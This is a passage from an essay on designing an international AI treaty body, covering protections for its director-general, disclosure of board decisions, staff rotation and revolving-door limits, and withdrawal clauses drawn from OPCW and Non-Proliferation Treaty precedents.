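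Courts often act too late to prevent capture. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then his successor had been in office for a year. A treaty could give the director-general a single fixed term and require a tribunal to confirm evidence of misconduct before any removal took effect.

Disclosure would make pressure easier to notice. The board could publish each member's vote, the reasons for its decisions, its experts' advice and a record of its meetings with companies. Some of this would reveal trade secrets or security flaws, but AI secrets go out of date quickly. A model design that was sensitive in 2028 may be of little use to anyone by 2030, so the board could release most of its confidential papers after two years. Ratings would need the same disclosure, with other members able to see the evidence and any late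 changes.

The OPCW rotates its staff, who normally leave after seven years, which makes it harder for a government to keep its own people in important posts. But the agency keeps losing experience, and under the same rule an AI regulator's staff might spend their last year looking for jobs at the companies they inspect. Banning them from taking such jobs for a year or two after they leave would help, if the regulator paid them during that time. The United States and China would probably insist on permanent seats, but the treaty could still rotate the chair and the leadership of inspection teams among other members.

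The right to leave is the protection that great powers value most, because no vote can take it away, and it is the one they have used most recently. The United States withdrew from an international deal on a 15% minimum corporate tax in 2025 and left the World Health Organization in January 2026. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* says the tax deal unravelled as a result of the US withdrawal. An AI agreement without an exit clause would probably never get the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate, so the practical question is how a member may leave.

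The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a loose withdrawal clause, which requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In 2003 it said it needed only one more day to leave. Under an AI treaty, a suspended notice should lapse, so that the state would have to give full notice again. The treaty could also require six months' notice, keep inspectors in place during that time and forbid the departing state to start any run above the limit. A determined government might ignore all of this, but the inspectors would see it, and the other members would have some time to decide whether to keep their own limits.
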